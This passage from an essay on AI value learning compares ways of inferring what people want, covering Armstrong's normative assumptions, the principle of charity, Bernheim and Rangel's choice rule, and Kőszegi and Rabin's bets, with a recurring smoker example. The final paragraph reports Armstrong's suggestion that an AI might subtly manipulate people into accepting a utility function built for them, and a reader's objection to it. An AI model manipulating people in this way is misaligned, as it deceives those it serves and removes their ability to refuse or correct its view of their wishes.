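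If we assume that his expressions of regret are accurate, he values the sword more. But he could still be an anti-rational agent who wants the sword, wants to lie about wanting it, and fails at lying every time.

Observing more behaviour now helps, which it didn't before. Suppose the man can do something to make himself more likely to get the sword. If he tries to get it and says afterwards that he wanted it, he seems rational. If he tries to avoid it and still says he wanted it, he seems anti-rational. An observer could still hold that the man is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, but that takes a more complicated planner. Simplicity couldn't pick out the right pair by itself, but it can help once an assumption connects the man's words to his wants.

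Regret isn't always accurate. The man may be speaking to a beloved relative who has just given him the phone, or talking about some other gift. The observer needs a rule for when to believe him, and the more complicated that rule becomes, the less simplicity can help. One commenter imagined a person with a disorder that makes her regret every choice, so her regret would be no evidence of her preferences.

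We could also ask people which of their regrets are genuine, or what they value. A second post titled *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on a large collection of such statements. People lie and deceive themselves, so the system would need labels showing which statements to discount. But those labels would also come from people, and could be misleading.

A commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both, any difference between action and approval must come from a bias in one or the other. For example, people seem to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison could reduce how many mistakes somebody has to label by hand. It still assumes that action and approval share the same preferences, which may be false if, for example, a patient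 says she approves of exercise only because her doctor is listening.

### Deciding what shouldn't matter

We don't call a person irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason for the change. The second *Normative assumptions* post concludes that judging someone irrational requires both some logic and a theory of which differences between situations are irrelevant.

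The post adds a third case to those of the random number and the rude seller, in which the shopper knows that the whole exchange, including her bid, will be broadcast to the world. Even if her bid changed by the same amount in all three cases, Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, her response to the broadcast perfectly rational, and her response to the private insult something in between.

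He explains these verdicts by the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people include a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, and treat small isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without becoming someone else. An insult fits into such a story, unlike a random number. He admits that the account is vague and that different people and cultures would fill it in differently.

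A commenter on the post pointed out that the same goes for money pumps. We don't think people enjoy going round in circles, so we say that the chess player who paid three fees to get back to her first opening made a mistake. But her choices can't establish that assumption about psychology.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked how to interpret a stranger whose language nobody has translated. What he says depends on both his beliefs and the meanings of his words, so the interpreter must infer both from one kind of evidence. Donald Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards and works out the meanings from there. In one of his examples, two friends watch a ketch sail past and one of them calls it a "yawl". Both boats have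 two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, his friend should probably conclude that he uses "yawl" for ketches, not that he has misjudged the position of a mast.

Davidson regarded charity as necessary. He argued that if we took someone to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have no grounds for saying what their beliefs were about.

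David Lewis applied the idea to desires as well. He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from a complete physical description of him. Lewis's rationalisation principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. His principle of charity requires that Karl believe and want roughly what we would in his place, with his history and evidence.

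Together these principles exclude the strangest accounts of the chess player who keeps her knights. The rationalisation principle rules out the anti-rational account, on which she hates every move she makes and has no good reason for any of them. Charity rules out the account on which she wants only to make exactly the moves she makes, since hardly anybody in her place would want that list of moves for its own sake. The rationalisation principle doesn't exclude this account, because it gives her a perfect reason for each move. Lewis later wrote, in the same spirit, that we should take people to want a long life, and not a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The principles also rule out treating the man with the sword as a failed liar, because it is more reasonable to want a sword and say so.

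But an observer who interprets people charitably can easily credit them with too much reason. If the chess player is fond of knights, all her moves are rational and her preference is ordinary, whereas if she overrates them, she is making a mistake in game after game. The charitable observer will therefore conclude that she is fond of them, even if she would be grateful to be corrected. He will likewise conclude that the woman who takes the doughnut at the counter prefers doughnuts to salad.

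The philosopher Richard Grandy suggested a correction in 1973, the principle of humanity. It says that an interpreter should attribute mistakes that are understandable in the circumstances, rather than simply as few mistakes as possible. This seems better, since overrating a favourite piece is an understandable mistake. But being fond of the piece is understandable too, so we can't use the principle to decide between the two explanations. It also depends on what the interpreter finds understandable, which varies between cultures.

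### Armstrong's research agenda

In 2019 Armstrong set out a more ambitious plan, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that September. He looks for preferences in how people picture situations. Someone on her way home may think that she could get mugged in a certain alley, and that she would rather not be. She is comparing two situations that differ in one respect and leaving everything else vague, which Armstrong calls a partial preference. He chooses to build a person's preferences from these comparisons, and says that this choice is a normative assumption.

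Because these comparisons take place inside the brain, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them, but an AI would have to find out what the brain's internal variables stand for. Armstrong proposes to do this by testing which of them predict which things in the outside world. The AI would then build a utility function in four steps:

- It collects partial preferences, together with their strength. Few of them are in anyone's mind at a given moment, so it also considers how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. Long ones could talk her into preferences she didn't have, and her answers about very strange situations get less weight.
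- It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has never thought about. A fear of muggers might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
- It adjusts their weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
- It adds up the results.

Suppose a woman's wish to win arguments has a weight of 6 and her wish to keep her friends has a weight of 5. If she has to choose, she argues. But if she also wishes she were less combative, strongly enough to halve the weight of winning, then keeping her friends outweighs winning by 5 to 3, and arguing counts as a mistake. If that wish were faint and reduced the weight of winning only to 5.5, arguing would still be what she wants.

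The procedure removes preferences that depend on false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, his utility function will contain happiness and respect but not the date. The procedure doesn't remove bad preferences, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function.

Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and thought parts of it were much more likely to help other approaches. One reader doubted the step in which the AI extends preferences to new situations. They valued conscious experiences that feel good, but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have those experiences, and didn't see how standard machine learning could. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged to the earlier task of connecting mental symbols with the world. A later post, *Full toy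 model for preference learning*, applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, partly to find out where the procedure fails.

### Choices that never conflict

Economists have looked for rules that don't require brain data. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to base their rule as closely as possible on what people choose. They describe each choice by the available options and an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that someone choosing for them should ignore. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

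Suppose a customer's choice at a café depends on the order of the menu:

| Available | Soup listed above salad | Salad listed above soup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soup and salad | Soup | Salad |
| Soup and pie | Soup | Soup |
| Salad and pie | Salad | Salad |
| Soup, salad and pie | Soup | Salad |

She never chooses pie when she could have soup or salad, so both rank above pie. But she sometimes chooses soup over salad and sometimes salad over soup, so neither ranks above the other. A waiter who brings her pie could clearly have done better, but the rule doesn't determine whether he should bring soup or salad.

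This gap in the ranking isn't indifference. Suppose the café adds a free roll to the salad, and she always prefers salad with a roll to salad without one. If she were indifferent between soup and plain salad, she should prefer salad with a roll to soup. But she may still pick whichever of those two comes higher on the menu, and then the rule doesn't rank them either.

A shopper hears a number between 0 and 99 before she bids on a keyboard, and her average bid ranges from $18.75 to $43.50 depending on the number. If we ignore the noise in her bids, she is better off with a keyboard at any price below that range and without one at any price above it. At a price within the range, such as $35, the rule doesn't rank buying a keyboard against not buying one.

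Choices that form a cycle cause less trouble. The chess player picks the Sicilian over the French, the French over the Caro-Kann, and the Caro-Kann over the Sicilian. Bernheim and Rangel would also look at what she picks when all three openings are available. If she picks the Sicilian, she has chosen it once when she could have had the Caro-Kann, so the Caro-Kann no longer ranks above it. The Sicilian still ranks above the French, and the French above the Caro-Kann. Nothing ranks above the Sicilian, so it is her best option of the three. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can never contain a cycle, because a person who faced all the options in the cycle at once would have to choose one of them, and that choice would break the cycle.

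Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their ranking never places another option on a menu above the one a person chooses from it. Any other ranking with this property omits some of the comparisons in theirs and adds none.

So no choice the analyst counts can be a mistake. If the chess player keeps her knight every time she could trade it, keeping it ranks above trading it, even in positions where keeping it loses her games. To say she made a mistake, the analyst has to exclude some of her choices, such as those she made before anyone told her the odds. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but would like the analyst to state his reasons, based on objective criteria where possible.

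The analyst also has to decide which features of a situation are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. A random number the person has just heard affects only her own act of choosing, so it is ancillary. This seems right for random numbers, but Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other cases are less clear and that analysts may draw the line in different places. The rule therefore contains a theory of what shouldn't matter, just as Armstrong's account of rationality does.

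### Bets that expose a false belief

Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even a complete record of choices can't show how someone would fare if she had no choice. A woman who shares whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may share out of guilt and be happier if the opportunity never came up. Economists who judge welfare by choices already rely on assumptions that choices can't test, so Kőszegi and Rabin think they might as well use assumptions that allow for mistakes.

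One method starts with a setting in which one preference is obvious, and uses that preference to find out what someone believes. For example, when a woman bets on a fair coin, we assume that money is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails.

| Flips she has just seen | She chooses | She turns down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three heads | $85 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $90 if tails |
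| Three tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails | $90 if heads, $120 if tails |
| None | $120 if heads, $90 if tails | $85 if heads, $120 if tails |

After three heads, she chooses a bet worth $102.50 on average over one worth $105. A dislike of risk can't explain this, because at even odds both bets give her a 50 per cent chance of $120, and the one she turns down pays more the rest of the time. So she must think that tails is more likely than heads. After three tails, she thinks the opposite. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result that hasn't come up for a while is due.

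Once we know about the woman's mistake, we can use it to infer a less obvious preference. After the coin lands heads three times, she is offered a bet on the next flip that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She prefers a bet that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. Because she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, and we can conclude that she likes oranges more than apples. An analyst who thought she believed the coin was fair would see her give up the fruit for nothing.

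A gambler who bets on tails after a run of heads may believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy, or she may have accurate beliefs and simply enjoy making that bet. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a theory of the second kind can be made to fit any behaviour. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it predicts what she will do in new situations, while the supposed taste for such bets has to be adjusted after each one.

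Dorst argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that ideal reasoners can commit the fallacy too, so the mistake needn't be a sign of poor reasoning. That matters if we want to assess the woman's intelligence, but to find out which fruit she likes, we only need to know what she expects.

The method's weak point is its assumption that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens. Ben took an umbrella because he expected rain, but he bet on dry weather because money was worth more to him when it was dry. From his bet, we would wrongly conclude that he expected sunshine. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin give a more realistic case. An investor whose savings are in shares will be poorer if the market falls, so she may bet on a fall even if she doesn't expect one, because she would need the money then.

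### Whether welfare judgements need a model of choice

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't depend on why people choose as they do. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue instead for an approach that starts from a model of how people choose.

*Categorize then choose* describes people who sort options into categories before choosing. Suppose a diner likes curry best, then pizza, then pasta. When she looks through a list of restaurants arranged by cuisine, she rules out everything except the Italian ones, if there are any, and picks her favourite dish from those. She never orders curry when pizza is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks pizza above curry, the reverse of her actual preference.

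An analyst who knows how the diner chooses would infer only that she prefers pizza to pasta, because she has never compared either with curry. Suppose she then sees a list arranged by price and orders the curry. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, her choices now conflict, so pizza and curry become unranked. The analyst who knows how she chooses can conclude that she prefers curry to pizza, since this was the only time she considered both.

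Manzini and Mariotti show that people who choose by category never display certain patterns of reversal, so choices can count against their model but can't prove it correct. A diner who really likes Italian food best, except when she is thinking about prices, would order the same meals as one who chooses by category. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes the general task as finding a reliable "way to disrespect choice", a phrase from Manzini and Mariotti.

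According to Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them into unwise decisions. This gives more definite answers than Bernheim and Rangel's rule would, but, as in inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst whose model of someone's mistakes is slightly wrong can reach very wrong conclusions about what that person wants.

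### One smoker and three rules

Suppose a woman decides every Sunday evening not to smoke the next day, and throws her cigarettes away. Every Monday at noon she buys a new packet and smokes. On Monday evening she says she wishes she hadn't. Each Sunday she also makes a small bet that she will get through Monday without smoking, and she always loses.

| Rule | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
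| Regret shows what she wants | What she says on Monday evening | Smoking is a mistake |
| Rank only choices that never conflict | Her choices on Sunday and Monday | Neither option ranks above the other |
| Use bets to find false beliefs | The bets she loses | She misjudges what she will do, but either choice could be the mistake |

If a smoker usually smokes on Mondays and later regrets it, the regret rule counts her smoking as a mistake, so a friend who hides her cigarettes on Monday morning is helping her. The rule gives a less clear answer if she also regrets the rare Monday when she doesn't smoke, and tells everyone she was miserable and should have had a cigarette. The friend then has to decide which regret to believe.

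Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict. Some people would disregard her choice on Monday because it comes from a lapse of self-control, while others would disregard her choice on Sunday because she can't properly appreciate a cigarette from a distance. Excluding either choice gives a complete ranking, but the two rankings are opposites. Since her choices can't settle which one to exclude, Bernheim and Rangel would keep both and accept that there is no answer. The friend then has no grounds for saying that hiding the cigarettes makes her better or worse off. Ferreira discusses another rule, which counts only choices made after rational deliberation. That rule would presumably favour her choice on Sunday.

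The lost bets show that she is wrong about something, which neither of the other rules could establish. Perhaps she overestimates her self-control. Her plan on Sunday then reflects what she wants, and on Monday she fails to carry it out. Or perhaps she has just smoked when she makes her plan, and can't imagine how strong the craving will be. Her choice on Monday is then better informed. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar case, of a woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics and then asks for them. They acknowledge that the two explanations have opposite implications for her welfare.

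They suggest looking for predictions that would separate such explanations. For example, someone could ask the smoker about her plans for Monday while she is craving a cigarette. If the problem is self-control, she should still plan not to smoke. If she can't imagine a craving that she isn't feeling, her plan should change with her state, and she should now expect to smoke. Some evidence from addicts supports the second effect. In a 2002 experiment that Kőszegi and Rabin describe, Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug at a fixed future time. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although all were choosing for the same situation.

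The method works less well if the smoker sometimes succeeds. She may then accept the bet to give herself a reason to hold out, rather than because she expects to win. Kőszegi and Rabin say they haven't found a way to identify beliefs in that case. If she knows that she will smoke and bets accordingly, nothing she does counts as a mistake under this rule, although she may regret every cigarette.

### Whether there is a fact to find

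These disagreements raise the question of whether the smoker has a preference that the rules could find. Kőszegi and Rabin interpret beliefs and utilities as real mental states and experiences. On this view, there is a fact about what she wants, her mistakes conceal it, and the three rules are better or worse ways of uncovering it. This fits how people ordinarily talk when they say that she can be wrong about herself and that an old friend may know better.

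Critics object that such accounts picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes all the errors. In this picture, the inner agent would always choose well without interference from the shell. Nobody has described this agent's psychology, and economists who write about its preferences take its rationality for granted.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that we should respect choices because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. Bernheim adds that inferring a person's hidden well-being from her choices raises serious conceptual difficulties, as does measuring it directly.

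Armstrong goes further and denies that "she prefers not to smoke" states a fact about the world. He calls it a stance, an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. Dennett's intentional stance is similar, but its purpose is to predict what a system will do, while Armstrong's is to work out what would satisfy it. An observer could predict every cigarette the smoker has by assuming that she is fully rational and changes her mind about smoking on Mondays, but he still wouldn't know whether hiding the packet would satisfy her preferences.

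Armstrong also explains why preferences seem to be facts. We understand other people by using our own minds as a model. This takes little effort and predicts their behaviour fairly well, so the wants we attribute to them feel like something we have observed. People once applied the same method to the weather and attributed it to angry gods. For an AI without a human mind to use as a model, it may be simpler to treat everybody as fully rational, and Armstrong thinks the AI would not be wrong to do so.

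A commenter on the post about regret noticed that Armstrong seems to assume there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Someone who believes in such facts could accept the same normative assumptions and treat them as evidence about what a person really wants. A more serious problem for Armstrong's view is that it is unclear how a stance for helping could fail, whereas a stance for prediction can fail by making false predictions. To say that one interpretation of the smoker helps her more than another, we already need to know what counts as helping her. Armstrong answers that we should use our own judgement about whether a normative assumption gives a good definition of what people want.

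In practice the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Both can agree that experiments could settle whether the smoker knows how strong her cravings will be. Suppose they show that she predicts her cravings perfectly, and she still decides on Sunday not to smoke, then smokes on Monday. Someone who believes that she has one real preference then needs a reason to think that her choice on one day reveals it and her choice on the other doesn't. Her behaviour can't give him that reason, so he has to add a normative assumption of his own.

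Letting the smoker decide may not work, because Armstrong expects that almost anyone who hears an AI announce "this is what you really prefer" will answer no, just because somebody else is saying it. He suggests involving people in the construction of their own utility functions. He also says that, if the result is safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. One reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less, and that it would be better to let them change the result whenever they disagreed with it. Under that rule, the smoker's utility function would presumably keep changing, since she would revise it every Monday at noon.
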